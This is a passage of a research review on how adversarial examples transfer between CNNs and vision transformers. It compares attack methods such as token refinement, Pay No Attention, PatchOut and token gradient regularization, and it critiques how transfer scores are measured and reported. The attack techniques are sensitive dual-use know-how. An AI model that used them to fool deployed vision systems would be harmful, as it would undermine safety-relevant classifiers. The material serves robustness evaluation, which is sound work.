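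Naseer and colleagues asked whether adversarial examples from transformers transferred badly because of "weak features or a weak attack". They had noticed that the largest version of DeiT was no better a surrogate than the smallest. With MIM, the momentum attack, at a budget of 16/255, examples from the largest version fooled ResNet-152 on 44.7% of images, compared with 45.6% for the smallest. The gap was wider against ViT-L, at 57.5% and 63.8%. The largest version has 17 times as many parameters and better features, so it should be at least as good a surrogate, and they therefore suspected the attack.

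### Self-ensemble and token refinement

Standard attacks use only the class token from the last block, but every block outputs one, and the model's final classifier can read any of them. If f₁ to fₙ are the blocks and g is the final classifier, stopping after block k gives a complete classifier of its own:

F_k(x) = g(f_k(… f₂(f₁(x))))

Naseer and colleagues treat a ViT with 12 blocks as 12 classifiers, which they call a self-ensemble. Their attack uses a joint loss over all the outputs to find a perturbation that fools the model at many depths. A perturbation that fools only the last block may depend on details that no other model shares.

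The weak point is that the first six blocks of DeiT classify almost nothing correctly this way. Training adjusted the classifier to the last block's class token only, so it can't make sense of the early ones. An attack gains little from fooling a classifier that is already wrong. Token refinement fixes this with a small module after each block:

1. Arrange the block's 196 patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, as they were in the image.
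2. Pass the grid through a convolutional block and average the result into one vector.
3. Pass the class token through a linear layer.
4. Add the two vectors and give the sum to the original classifier.

Naseer and colleagues froze the rest of the model and trained only these modules, for one pass through ImageNet's training set. This took less than a day on one GPU, even for DeiT-B, and made the early blocks much better classifiers. The attacker needs training images but no access to the target.

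### ViT-L under fifteen attacks

The results for ViT-L as the target show how much the surrogate and the method matter. All the attacks had a budget of 16/255, and the iterative ones ran for ten steps on 5,000 ImageNet images. VGG19 and MNAS are CNNs, and DeiT-S is the middle-sized DeiT. DIM is MIM with random resizing and padding of the image before most gradient computations. The table gives the share of images on which ViT-L changed its answer:

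| Surrogate | PGD | MIM | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 5.94% | 12.80% | 16.86% |
| MNAS | 8.04% | 18.88% | 25.06% |
| DeiT-S | 37.84% | 63.38% | 62.62% |
| DeiT-S, self-ensemble | 44.30% | 71.78% | 76.22% |
| DeiT-S, self-ensemble with refined tokens | 60.86% | 84.30% | 78.88% |

(Six of the nine PGD figures for VGG19 in the paper repeat its FGSM figures exactly, which looks like a copying error. The one for ViT-L does not.)

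Someone who tested ViT-L only with PGD examples transferred from VGG19 would conclude that it withstands 94% of adversarial examples. It withstands about 16% of those from the strongest attack in the table, and ViT-L/16 withstood none from earlier white-box attacks at nearly the same budget.

Switching the surrogate from VGG19 to DeiT-S adds 32 points with PGD and 51 points with MIM. Switching from PGD to MIM adds 7 points on VGG19 and 26 points on DeiT-S. Each change adds more when combined with the other, so the share of the rise due to the surrogate depends on which change is counted first. The self-ensemble then adds 8 points to MIM, and refinement adds another 13.

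In this table, switching to a surrogate closer to the target helps more than switching to a better attack method. A tester who had only VGG19 and tried all three methods would have got no further than 16.86%, which would not have exposed the problem. The self-ensemble can't be used with VGG19, which has no class tokens.

### From DeiT to ResNet-152

The answer to the original question, about transformers as surrogates, is clearer. When MIM was run on DeiT-B, the self-ensemble raised the fooling rate on ResNet-152 from 44.66% to 54.30%, and refinement raised it to 70.18%. The odd ordering by size also disappeared. With refined tokens, the rate on ResNet-152 rose with the size of the DeiT, from 54.0% to 61.7% to 70.2%. DeiT-B's features were already useful for transfer, but the standard attack had failed to use them.

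For the smallest DeiT, the self-ensemble without refinement added almost nothing against ResNet-152 (from 45.56% to 45.58%). This fits the explanation, since that model had not underperformed.

Naseer and colleagues go further and attribute the low transfer entirely to poor attacks. That claim is too strong for MIM, because the same refined attack from DeiT-B fooled ViT-S on 94.1% of images, so transferring to a CNN may still have made the attack less effective. The evidence from DIM is more mixed. Its refined version fooled the CNN ResNet-152 on 84.9% of images but the large transformer ViT-L on only 78.9%, even though the surrogate was also a transformer.

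### Ignoring attention and skipping patches

*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Pay No Attention attack. It computes the surrogate's attention weights normally but treats them as constants during backpropagation, so the gradient runs through the values and not through the attention weights. Wei and colleagues argue that the attention pattern is highly specific to one model, so a perturbation that depends on shifting it is unlikely to work on another. Dropping the attention gradients also makes the attack rely less on interactions between patches, which earlier work had linked to poor transfer.

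To test this, they divided the 12 attention layers of ViT-B/16 into three groups of four and tried all eight combinations of keeping or dropping each group's attention gradients. The attacks transferred best when they dropped all three groups' gradients and worst when they kept them all.

Their second change, PatchOut, applies the perturbation to a random 130 of the 196 patches at each step. The perturbation then can't depend on all the patches working together, because a third of them are missing each time. They also added a term to the loss that rewards a larger L2 norm, which pushes pixel values further from the original within the same L-infinity budget. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, the average success rates on other models were:

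| Added to the basic ten-step attack | ViTs | CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.0% | 10.6% | 5.5% |
| PatchOut | 34.9% | 12.6% | 7.1% |
| L2 term | 37.8% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
| No attention gradients | 42.5% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| All three | 59.2% | 36.2% | 23.9% |

The L2 term improved transfer nearly as much as dropping the attention gradients, although it is not specific to transformers. The attack took ten steps of 1.6/255, so a pixel value could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. Many values presumably stopped well short, and the L2 term moved them outward. Some low transfer rates may therefore come from attacks that use only part of their perturbation budget. Measuring the average perturbation size is an easy way to check this before attributing a low rate to a poor surrogate or a robust target.

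Momentum also keeps pixels moving in one direction, and it is a strong baseline. With the same surrogate, momentum alone reached a 35.6% success rate on ordinary CNNs, about the same as all three additions together without momentum. When Wei and colleagues combined the additions with momentum, the rate rose to 48.8%.

Attack methods designed for CNNs can do worse than the basic attack on a transformer. One of them, which corrupts the image regions that CNNs rely on, fooled every ViT in the study on less than 4% of images, while the basic attack fooled each on at least 20%. Wei and colleagues also found the self-ensemble weak on average, because two of their four surrogates, PiT-B and Visformer-S, have few class tokens or none. However, they left out token refinement because it needs ImageNet's training data and extra computation, so they tested only the weaker half of the method.

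It is a little surprising that ignoring attention works. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the attention weights contribute only about a twentieth as much to the gradient as the values do, so dropping their contribution should make little difference. But that figure was a median, which can hide a few very large entries.

### Token gradient regularization

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) targeted large entries of this kind in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*. During backpropagation through each block, their attack finds the tokens with the highest and lowest gradients in each channel and sets those gradients to zero. In an attention map, where each entry belongs to a pair of tokens, it sets the entire row and column to zero. It multiplies the remaining gradients by 0.25 in the attention maps and the feed-forward layers, and by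 0.75 in the layers that compute queries, keys and values.

Suppose, for example, that four tokens contribute +0.2, +0.3, +0.4 and −2.0 to the gradient for one pixel value. The total is −1.1, so the attack lowers the pixel because of a single token. Without the highest and lowest contributions, the total is +0.5, and the attack raises the pixel. Raising it is more likely to work on another model if the −2.0 comes from a quirk of the surrogate, but if the −2.0 comes from a feature that all models share, removing it makes the attack worse.

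Zhang and colleagues assume that extreme gradients are mostly quirks. As support, they report that the variance of the gradients inside ViT-B/16 averaged 38.7 with MIM and 4.4 with their method. This is weak support, because multiplying gradients by 0.25 divides their variance by 16 even if no outlier is removed. Better evidence comes from varying how many extreme tokens they removed. Transfer improved when they removed one at each end instead of none, and fell once they removed more than three.

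With a budget of 16/255 and ten steps, the method beat the best earlier attacks by an average of 8.8 points on ViT targets and 6.2 points on CNN targets. Some of the success rates on a 152-layer ResNet were:

| Surrogate | MIM | No attention gradients | Token gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 29.4% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| PiT-B | 29.6% | 53.0% | 64.8% |

Most of the gain comes from regularizing the attention maps. Doing only that raised the average success rate of attacks transferred from ViT-B/16 to other transformers from 56.2% to 67.4%, while regularizing everything raised it to 73.6%. Regularizing only the feed-forward layers added about one point. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' view that attacks overfit to their surrogate through the attention gradients.

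Lovisotto and colleagues strengthened their white-box attack by targeting the attention scores, but a transfer attack works better when it ignores the gradients through those scores. The best white-box attack on the surrogate therefore may not produce the examples that transfer best.

### Randomly altered surrogates

The reported rates for newer methods are much higher, but their budgets differ. *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses the same 16/255 and ten steps. It builds on the observation that a ViT does more computation than it needs, because many tokens and attention heads carry similar information. An attacker can therefore disturb the surrogate's internals at each step without stopping it from working, and a perturbation that works on many disturbed versions of the surrogate should depend less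 on any one of them.

Their attack randomly drops attention weights, swaps attention patterns between heads, mixes in tokens from the clean image, and averages several thinned-out copies of the feed-forward layers. It learns during the attack which of these changes to use in each block. It also adds up to 400 tokens, trained to make the surrogate harder to fool, because examples that fool a more robust surrogate tend to transfer better.

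When attacks made on ViT-B/16 were transferred to ResNet-50, MIM succeeded on 39.4% of images, token gradient regularization on 53.4% and the new method on 77.7%. The new method's reported average of 86.9% includes the white-box result on ViT-B/16 itself, and without that result the average is 85.0%. PGN, a general method that looks for flat regions of the loss, reached 68.9% on ResNet-50 without any changes specific to transformers. As with momentum, much of the improvement comes from a good general method.

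### Attacks on self-supervised features

*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, ICCV 2025) used a smaller budget of 10/255. It trained a generator, a network that turns an image into an adversarial example in one pass, on the 1.28 million ImageNet training images. The generator learns to change the internal features of two ViTs trained without labels: DINO, which learned to recognise different views of the same image and captures overall shapes, and MAE, which learned to fill in hidden patches and captures local texture.

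The attack targets DINO's keys and MAE's queries in the second-to-last layer, and gives more weight to patches that the class token attends to. It fooled ResNet-50 on 81.7% of images, compared with 35.1% for token gradient regularization from an ordinary ViT-B/16. Liu and colleagues measured 53.4% for token gradient regularization on the same two architectures, and Wu and colleagues' smaller budget of 10/255 probably explains much of the difference. Their 81.7% is therefore a stronger result than 77.7% at 16/255, although the generator needs far more preparation.

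Their comparisons also show that a well-chosen surrogate helps only if the attack method can exploit it. CDA, an older generator attack, fooled the transformer PiT-B on 5.9% of images when trained on ResNet-152 and on 59.7% when trained on ViT-B/16. With BIA, another generator attack, the same switch lowered the rate from 11.4% to 6.4%.

Ensemble adversarial training also did badly against Wu and colleagues' attack, which fooled an Inception ResNet v2 trained this way on 52.5% of images. The strongest transfer attack in Tramèr and colleagues' tests succeeded on only 27.0%, even with a larger budget. Token gradient regularization succeeded on 21.7%, so a tester using that method in 2025 could still have wrongly concluded that the old claim of strong black-box robustness held.

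### A budget that does not bind

All the large gains so far come from adversarial examples crafted on transformers. *Latent Transfer Attack* instead crafts them on ResNet-50 and reports an average success rate of 86.5% against four transformers, compared with 72.8% for the best earlier method. The paper gives a perturbation budget of 16/255, but the attack does not enforce it.

The attack encodes the image with the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion, changes the encoded version, and decodes it. Its loss includes a penalty for pixel values in the decoded image that go over the budget, but there is no hard limit, so the attack can exceed the budget if doing so raises the surrogate's loss enough.

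The paper's image-quality figures show that it does. PSNR, a standard measure of how closely two images match, is

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / r)

where r is the root-mean-square change in grey levels. If no pixel value moves by more than 16, r can't exceed 16, and PSNR can't be lower than 24.05 decibels. The attack's images average 22.26 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 18.75 with VGG-16. These correspond to typical changes of about 20 and 29 grey levels, when the largest change should be 16.

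Average success also barely changed with the stated budget, staying between 89.5% and 89.9% as the budget rose from 4/255 to 32/255. The autoencoder helps explain this. Encoding and decoding an image without any attack gives a PSNR of 25.98, or a typical change of about 13 grey levels, so the attack could hardly have stayed within 4/255.

The 71.3% success rate against ViT-B/16 is therefore not comparable with results from attacks that clip the change to every pixel to the budget. The images may still be a realistic threat, since an attacker needn't respect an L-infinity limit. In a study, eight participants took 19.0% of them for unmodified photographs, compared with 19.2% for one of the clipped attacks. For a fair comparison, a tester could clip the finished images to 16/255 and measure their success rate again.

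### From CNNs to transformers within the budget

Clipped attacks now do well in this direction too. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) clips the perturbation to 16/255 after each of ten steps. At each step, the attack makes 20 copies of the image, warps each as though the camera had moved, and averages the gradients. The perturbation has to work on all the warped copies, so it can't depend on how particular pixels line up with the surrogate's filters. A variant, PIA-Mix, uses random resizing and local mixing for about half of the copies.

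They also added the warping to OPS, a more expensive attack that searches over many image transformations and small perturbations. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate in every row, the success rates on four transformers were:

| Attack | ViT | LeViT | ConViT | PiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 21.1% | 22.0% | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| PIA-Mix | 64.5% | 86.9% | 58.5% | 76.2% |
| OPS | 79.5% | 92.2% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
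| OPS with perspective warping | 82.3% | 94.4% | 83.6% | 93.8% |

The average rises from 19% to 89% with the same surrogate, targets and budget, so the method explains all of the difference. In 2021, switching methods on VGG19 had changed the ViT-L result by only 11 points. A tester who can't find a surrogate close to the target now has a reasonable alternative, but it takes much more computation.

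Other recent work tries to improve the surrogate or the way an attack combines gradients. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that adversarially trained surrogates produce examples that transfer better than those from ordinary surrogates, in both directions between CNNs and ViTs. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, attack several models at once and separate the gradients of image areas the models attend to from those of other areas. They report average gains of 15.0% and 9.6% over two earlier ensemble attacks. *Season* (2026) attributes poor transfer from CNNs to ViTs to a conflict between coarse and fine patterns in the gradient, and makes the two kinds of update orthogonal so that they interfere less. It improved all eight attacks it was added to, which gives some support to Shao and colleagues' frequency explanation.

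### What remains of the 2021 claim

Mahmood and colleagues found in 2021 that MIM examples from ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 on 23.8% of images. Five years later, Liang and colleagues got a close result, 21.1%, for a similar pair of models. At budgets near 16/255, the claim that adversarial examples hardly transfer between CNNs and transformers was true only of the attacks people were using at the time.

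Attacks don't always transfer better within a model family than across families, so transfer between two models is better measured than inferred from their families. In Liu and colleagues' tests with MIM, examples from the transformer PiT-B fooled the convolutional ResNet-50 on 39.4% of images and the transformer ViT-B/16 on only 26.6%. Examples from a small Swin, another transformer, also transferred better to ResNet-50 than to ViT-B/16.

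Low transfer is still informative at very small budgets. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found almost no transfer at 1/255, and the newer results all come from budgets of at least 10/255. White-box attacks already defeat ordinary ViTs at 4/255, so a rerun of OPS with perspective warping would be most useful at budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. If it still fooled few ViTs there, the 2021 claim would hold for small perturbations, but that would not make the ViTs any more robust.

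## Choices that distort transfer scores

Three studies from 2026 ran the same transfer attack, OPS, from a ResNet-50 to a ViT with a budget of 16/255. The attack fooled the ViT on 65.0% of images in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 79.5% in the study by Liang and colleagues, and 90.6% in the study by Wang, Ge and colleagues. Because the attack, architectures and budget were nominally the same, the 26-point spread must come from less visible choices, such as the trained weights or test images each team used.

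A transfer score overstates the target model's robustness when the attack misses adversarial examples that exist. It also overstates how well attacks transfer when it counts mistakes that have little to do with a weakness shared by the source and target models. Several choices reduce one problem but worsen the other, so a setting chosen to avoid overstating transfer can make the target look more robust than it is.

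### The surrogate and the targets

Most early transfer studies used CNNs as both surrogates and targets. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, reran 12 attacks on 18 ImageNet models of four types: CNNs, transformers, spiking networks (whose units send discrete pulses) and dynamic networks (which vary their computation from image to image). With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, some of the success rates were:

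| Attack | DenseNet-121 (CNN) | VGG16 (CNN) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.0% | 40.9% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| MIM | 67.1% | 62.0% | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| SGM | 84.6% | 85.4% | 13.4% | 4.8% |
| LinBP | 92.9% | 91.5% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

SGM and LinBP both change how gradients flow back through the surrogate. Someone who tested LinBP only on CNNs would conclude that it nearly always transfers, while someone who tested ViT-B/16 only with LinBP from this ResNet would conclude that the ViT is very robust. The ranking of the attacks also depends on the target, since LinBP transfers better than SGM to these CNNs but worse to the transformers.

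Yu and colleagues conclude that earlier work often overestimated transfer, and they propose stricter scores, including the number of models each example fools and the share of examples that fool all 18. The highest average was 9.5 models, counting the surrogate, DeiT-B/16. The highest share was 5.6%, with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. Fooling all 18 models is so hard that a low share was almost certain, and an attacker usually needs to fool only one. The gap between CNN and transformer targets is better evidence for their conclusion, but it reflects the attacks of 2023, and OPS has since closed much of it at the same budget.

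Naming the surrogate's architecture doesn't identify which weights were used. Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that torchvision, a popular library of pretrained models, has released new ResNet weights that were trained with stronger augmentation and are more robust. Two papers that name "ResNet-50" may therefore have used different models, which could explain part of the spread in the OPS results.

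### The budget

Many transfer studies use a budget of 16/255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that changes this large can damage an image so badly that many models misclassify it, including models with no weakness in common. They recommend four controls:

- untargeted attacks at 4/255, which they treat as the main test
- targeted attacks at 16/255
- attacks between an ordinary and an adversarially trained model of the same architecture
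- a common set of images that every model classifies correctly before the attack

With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and an ordinary ViT-B as the target, changing the budget and the goal had these effects:

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 16/255, on the surrogate itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 3.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| BFA | 30.6% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 27.0% |
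| AWT | 39.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| MEF | 33.8% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| OPS | 65.0% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 100.0% |

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, even OPS fooled the ViT on only 8.2% of images. The 2021 finding that attacks transfer poorly from CNNs to transformers therefore still holds at this budget, at least when the surrogate is a ResNet-50.

It is less clear how much of the success at 16/255 is due to distortion. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that plain PGD run on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled four ordinary models on an average of 78.5% of images. With the same budget, plain PGD run on an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged only 6.2%. If the size of the change were enough to break these models, both attacks should have worked. The examples from the robust Swin-B may destroy more of the image's content, or they may exploit features that all the models use, and this experiment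 can't separate the two explanations.

A large perturbation budget can raise transfer scores because the perturbation distorts the image enough to fool the model. One attack in *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) adds the same fixed perturbation to every image. It fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 8.9% of images at 4/255 and on 70.8% at 16/255, so at the larger budget an attack can often succeed without being tailored to the image. Distortion alone doesn't explain this result, however, because the perturbation was computed on a similar network. A tester can check for distortion by shuffling the finished perturbations among the images or by using random perturbations of the same size. If these succeed nearly as often as the real attack, the score mostly reflects distortion.

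A small budget carries the opposite risk of making a vulnerable model look robust. OPS at 4/255 left the ordinary ViT-B with 91.8% accuracy, although white-box attacks at that budget reduce the accuracy of ordinary ViTs to essentially zero. Because it is hard for an attack to transfer at 4/255, high accuracy under a transfer attack at that budget is very weak evidence that a model is robust.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

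An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to make it predict one chosen class. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image, so distortion alone will rarely produce the chosen one. Targeted attacks are therefore a good control against exaggerated transfer, but they greatly overstate robustness. At 16/255, OPS produced the chosen class on 10.6% of the ViT's images and some wrong class on 65.0%.

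A low targeted rate may also mean that the attack failed on its own surrogate. AWT produced the chosen class on only 13.6% of images on the surrogate, and BFA on 27.0%, so their near-zero rates on the ViT are weak evidence about transfer. PGD's rate of zero is more informative because PGD succeeded almost every time on the surrogate.

Targeted attacks may also need more steps. Wang, Zheng and colleagues list ten steps for both targeted and untargeted attacks, while Wang, Ge and colleagues allowed 300 for targeted attacks. The second team also tested L2T, a method the first team did not test. L2T learns which image transformations to apply as it runs. With 300 steps, its targeted attacks transferred from a ResNet-50 to a ViT on 41.5% of images. Targeted transfer to a transformer is harder than untargeted transfer, but it is no longer negligible at 16/255.

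### Steps, computation and baselines

Using too few or too many steps can lower the transfer rate and make the target look more robust. The effect can be small for attacks that use momentum. When Djilani and colleagues increased MIM from 10 steps to 50 at 16/255, its success rate rose from 88.8% to 93.8% on an ordinary ResNet-50 and from 10.5% to 12.7% on an adversarially trained one. A second run with several times as many steps is an easy way to check whether the step count matters.

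Two attacks with the same number of steps may use very different amounts of computation. In Djilani and colleagues' settings, ten steps took 10 model calls per image for MIM, 60 for VMI-FGSM, which samples the gradient at nearby points, and 150 for Admix, which mixes in other images. Part of a newer attack's lead at equal step counts may therefore come from extra computation.

Weak baselines can also make a new attack look better than it is. Wang, Ge and colleagues reviewed more than 100 attacks and evaluated them under common settings on 13 targets: four CNNs, four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) and five defended systems. Several newer attacks did worse than older ones. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, VMI-FGSM fooled the ViT on 31.9% of images, compared with 13.2% and 15.1% for two later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, and 14.5% for plain MIM.

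They attribute such results to unfair comparisons in the original papers, which left out strong rivals or compared attacks of different kinds. Some papers, for example, compared input-transforming attacks only with attacks that adjust the gradient, which are often weaker. They recommend comparing attacks of the same kind and reporting the computation each one needs. In their results, a robustness tester who chose AdaMSI-FGM because it is newer than VMI-FGSM would have found fewer than half as many adversarial examples for the ViT.

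### Which images count

Studies also disagree about what counts as a success. Suppose a target misclassifies 200 of 1,000 images before any attack. An attack from a surrogate then makes it fail on 80 of the other 800. Among the 200, the attack changes 40 answers to a different wrong answer and happens to correct 10. The surrogate itself fails on 500 of the 800, and 75 of those also fool the target. The same attack could then have any of these success rates:

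| What the study counts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on all images | 270 of 1,000 | 27.0% |
| Changed answers on all images | 130 of 1,000 | 13.0% |
| Wrong answers on images the target got right beforehand | 80 of 800 | 10.0% |
| The same, but only for examples that fooled the surrogate | 75 of 500 | 15.0% |

Wang, Ge and colleagues count an attack as successful if the target's answer is wrong, and they don't mention removing images that the target misclassifies even without an attack. Djilani and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer changes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues and Mahmood and colleagues start with images that the models classify correctly.

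Yu and colleagues counted only examples that fooled the surrogate. They also kept only images that their seven surrogate models classified correctly, but the 11 models they used only as targets may have misclassified some of those images before any attack. PGD examples from ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 on 10.2% of images and a spiking network on 57.3%. They attribute the high rate to the fragility of spiking networks, but some of it may come from images the network already misclassified.

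In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, the success rates of the 27 attacks that work by adjusting the gradient ranged from 7.5% to 68.4% on the ViT, but only from 39.7% to 49.7% on a CNN with adversarial training. This is probably because the CNN misclassified almost 40% of the images before any attack, and these errors were counted as successes. If the figure was 39%, and no attack corrected an error, the plain ten-step attack, with a reported rate of 39.7%, fooled the CNN on only about 1% of the images it had classified correctly. For OPS, the reported 60.9% becomes about 36%. Success rates that hardly change from one attack to the next are a sign of this problem.

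Removing these images leaves easier ones, which lower the transfer rate and make the target look more robust. The effect is likely to be stronger when a study includes many models or a very weak one.

### Adversarially trained targets

Most transfer attacks have a record mainly against ordinary models. *RobustBlack* tests them on adversarially trained ones. Its abstract counts 13 black-box attacks and eight defences, though the main experiments list 14 and nine. Djilani and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 4/255. These are some of the success rates from an ordinary WideResNet surrogate, next to each model's robust accuracy on RobustBench:

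| Target | Robust accuracy | MIM | Admix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 0% | 57.8% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 25.3% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 35.0% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem, adversarial training | 48.1% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L combined | 58.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Swin-L, adversarial training | 59.6% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

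The collapse is partly real, since these models also resist white-box attacks much better than an ordinary ResNet does. But the transfer scores overstate their robustness. AutoAttack succeeded on 26.0% of images for Swin-L, while no attack that relied on transfer alone exceeded 1.2%. One attack that queried the target, Square Attack, did better, reaching 8.7%.

Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness is a useful guide to black-box robustness. This holds when comparing ordinary with adversarially trained models, where the gap is large, but not for the combined model, which did worse than ResNet-18 under both transfer attacks even though its robust accuracy was 33 points higher. They suspect the ranking reversed because one of the combined networks had ordinary training and resembles the surrogate.

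### Matching the surrogate's robustness to the target's

An attacker can also use an adversarially trained surrogate. Djilani and colleagues compared the two kinds of surrogate at 4/255, with these results for two of their attacks:

| Target | Attack | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | GHOST | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | BASES | 81.1% | 17.9% |
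| Swin-L, adversarial training | GHOST | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Swin-L, adversarial training | BASES | 1.3% | 12.6% |

GHOST randomly varies the surrogate's internal connections. BASES attacks several surrogates at once and uses queries to the target to set the weight of each. Across all the attacks, robust surrogates did 35.2 points worse on average against the ordinary ResNet-50 and about 6.4 points better against the robust targets.

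Robustness may not explain all of the gain for BASES, because its robust surrogates included a Swin-B from the same team as the Swin-L target. GHOST's gain is better evidence that robustness helps, since its only surrogate was a CNN. LGV, which retrains the surrogate before attacking, gained much less from a robust surrogate. Djilani and colleagues found that LGV's retrained models had 0% robust accuracy, compared with an average of 51.5% for GHOST's variants. A tester should therefore measure the surrogate's robustness after any preparation for the attack.

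The best surrogate also depends on the perturbation budget. At 16/255, PGD examples made on Wang, Zheng and colleagues' robust Swin-B fooled an ordinary ViT-B on 71.4% of images, compared with 3.0% for examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50. At 4/255, PGD fooled the robust Swin-B itself on only 32.4% of images, so there was often no successful example to transfer. This may be why robust surrogates did badly against the ordinary ResNet-50 in *RobustBlack*.

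### Architecture or shared robustness

A shared architecture is not enough for high transfer, although researchers often explain transfer rates by how similar the two architectures are. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested transfer between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. At 4/255, seven attacks fooled the robust model on 0.4% to 2.2% of images and the ordinary one on 1.4% to 6.4%. Mahmood and colleagues' rates of nearly 90% between two ordinary ResNets suggest that architecture still matters when the training is similar.

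Transfer between different robust architectures was also low in absolute terms, averaging 5.8% for PGD at 4/255. But these targets resist white-box attacks too, so Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide the transfer rate by the white-box success rate on the same target. PGD examples from a robust ResNet-50 fooled a robust ViT-B on 8.4% of images, and white-box PGD fooled it on 42.0%, a ratio of 20%. For the ordinary versions of these two models, the transfer rate was 1.4%. The ratio was also about 1.4%, because white-box attacks defeat ordinary ViTs almost every time at this budget.

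The raw transfer rates here are misleading for comparing the two ViTs. Adversarial training raised the ViT's accuracy under white-box PGD from almost zero to 58.0%. But the adversarially trained ViT withstood 91.6% of the examples from its matching ResNet, while the ordinary ViT withstood 98.6% of those from its own, so on transfer alone adversarial training would seem to have made the ViT less robust.

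Wang, Zheng and colleagues think robust training pushes models towards the same remaining weaknesses. To test this, they classified each pixel value by whether it raises the loss, lowers it or hardly affects it, and compared these maps between models. The similarity was close to zero whenever a pair included an ordinary model, and positive when both models were robust. *RobustBlack* also reports that robust targets' gradients align better with those of robust surrogates.

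The same pattern appeared in four vision transformers that encode images for a question-answering language model. Adversarial examples made with the ordinary encoder, CLIP, fooled systems using robust encoders on at most 0.6% of questions. Examples made with one robust encoder fooled systems using a different robust encoder on 6.0% to 11.8%. White-box attacks on the robust systems succeeded on only about 13%, so some transfer attacks between robust encoders were nearly as effective.

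The choice of attack affects transfer between robust classifiers when the perturbation budget is larger. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also argue that this transfer doesn't depend on a sophisticated attack, because OPS averaged 5.9% at 4/255, almost the same as PGD. But at 16/255, OPS averaged 48.5% and PGD 37.2%.

Their transfer rates were highest against purifiers, which try to remove perturbations before an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies the image. PGD on the classifier alone fooled eight purified systems on an average of about 16% of images at 4/255. When the surrogate also included a small diffusion purifier, the average rose to about 79%. Replacing that purifier with a simple averaging filter cut success against DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, from 63.6% to 7.4%. As in Uesato and colleagues' tests, leaving the defence out of the surrogate made the systems look much safer than they were,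 and so did using a poor approximation of the defence.

The 79% probably overstates what an outside attacker could achieve, because the surrogate contained the target's own classifier. Some of the errors may also have existed before the attack. The paper reports clean accuracies of 87.0% to 97.8% for the purified systems, so each system misclassified some test images before they were attacked.

### What a transfer result must report

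- The exact weights of the surrogate and target, and whether either had adversarial training
- The norm and budget, and whether the attack enforces the limit on the saved image file
- The goal, and for targeted attacks how the tester chose the class
- The number and size of the steps, and the gradient computations per image
- The rule for selecting images, the target's clean accuracy on them, and the definition of success
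- The attack's success rate on the surrogate itself
- The white-box success rate on the target, with the same images and budget
- At large budgets, the success rate of random or shuffled perturbations of the same size

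## Testing when the attacker cannot see the weights

An operator who keeps a model's weights secret may only want to claim that outsiders can't fool it. A transfer test is the right kind of evidence for that claim, provided it models a strong attacker. Let R_out(ε) be the model's robust accuracy under the most damaging attack that anyone without the weights could mount. For any particular attack A that such a person could run,

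R(ε) ≤ R_out(ε) ≤ R_A(ε)

A white-box test estimates R, which may be much lower than R_out if outsiders can't find most of the adversarial examples. A transfer test is meant to estimate R_out, but an outsider with a better surrogate than the tester's will cause more errors than the test did.

A test should give the simulated attacker plenty of data and a surrogate well matched to the target. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material*, the attacker trained VGG-16, a CNN, on labels obtained from a ViT-B/16, then used adversarial examples made on the VGG-16 to attack the ViT. The ViT kept 79.9% accuracy when the attacker had 10% of CIFAR-10's training images, and 46.8% when the attacker had all of them. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) confirms Djilani and colleagues' finding that defended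 surrogates usually work better against defended targets, and undefended surrogates against undefended ones. The benefit of a defended surrogate was large for the four attacks that worked best on defended targets, including OPS. A tester who doesn't know which kind of surrogate the attacker will choose should test with both.

### An ensemble of a transformer and a BiT

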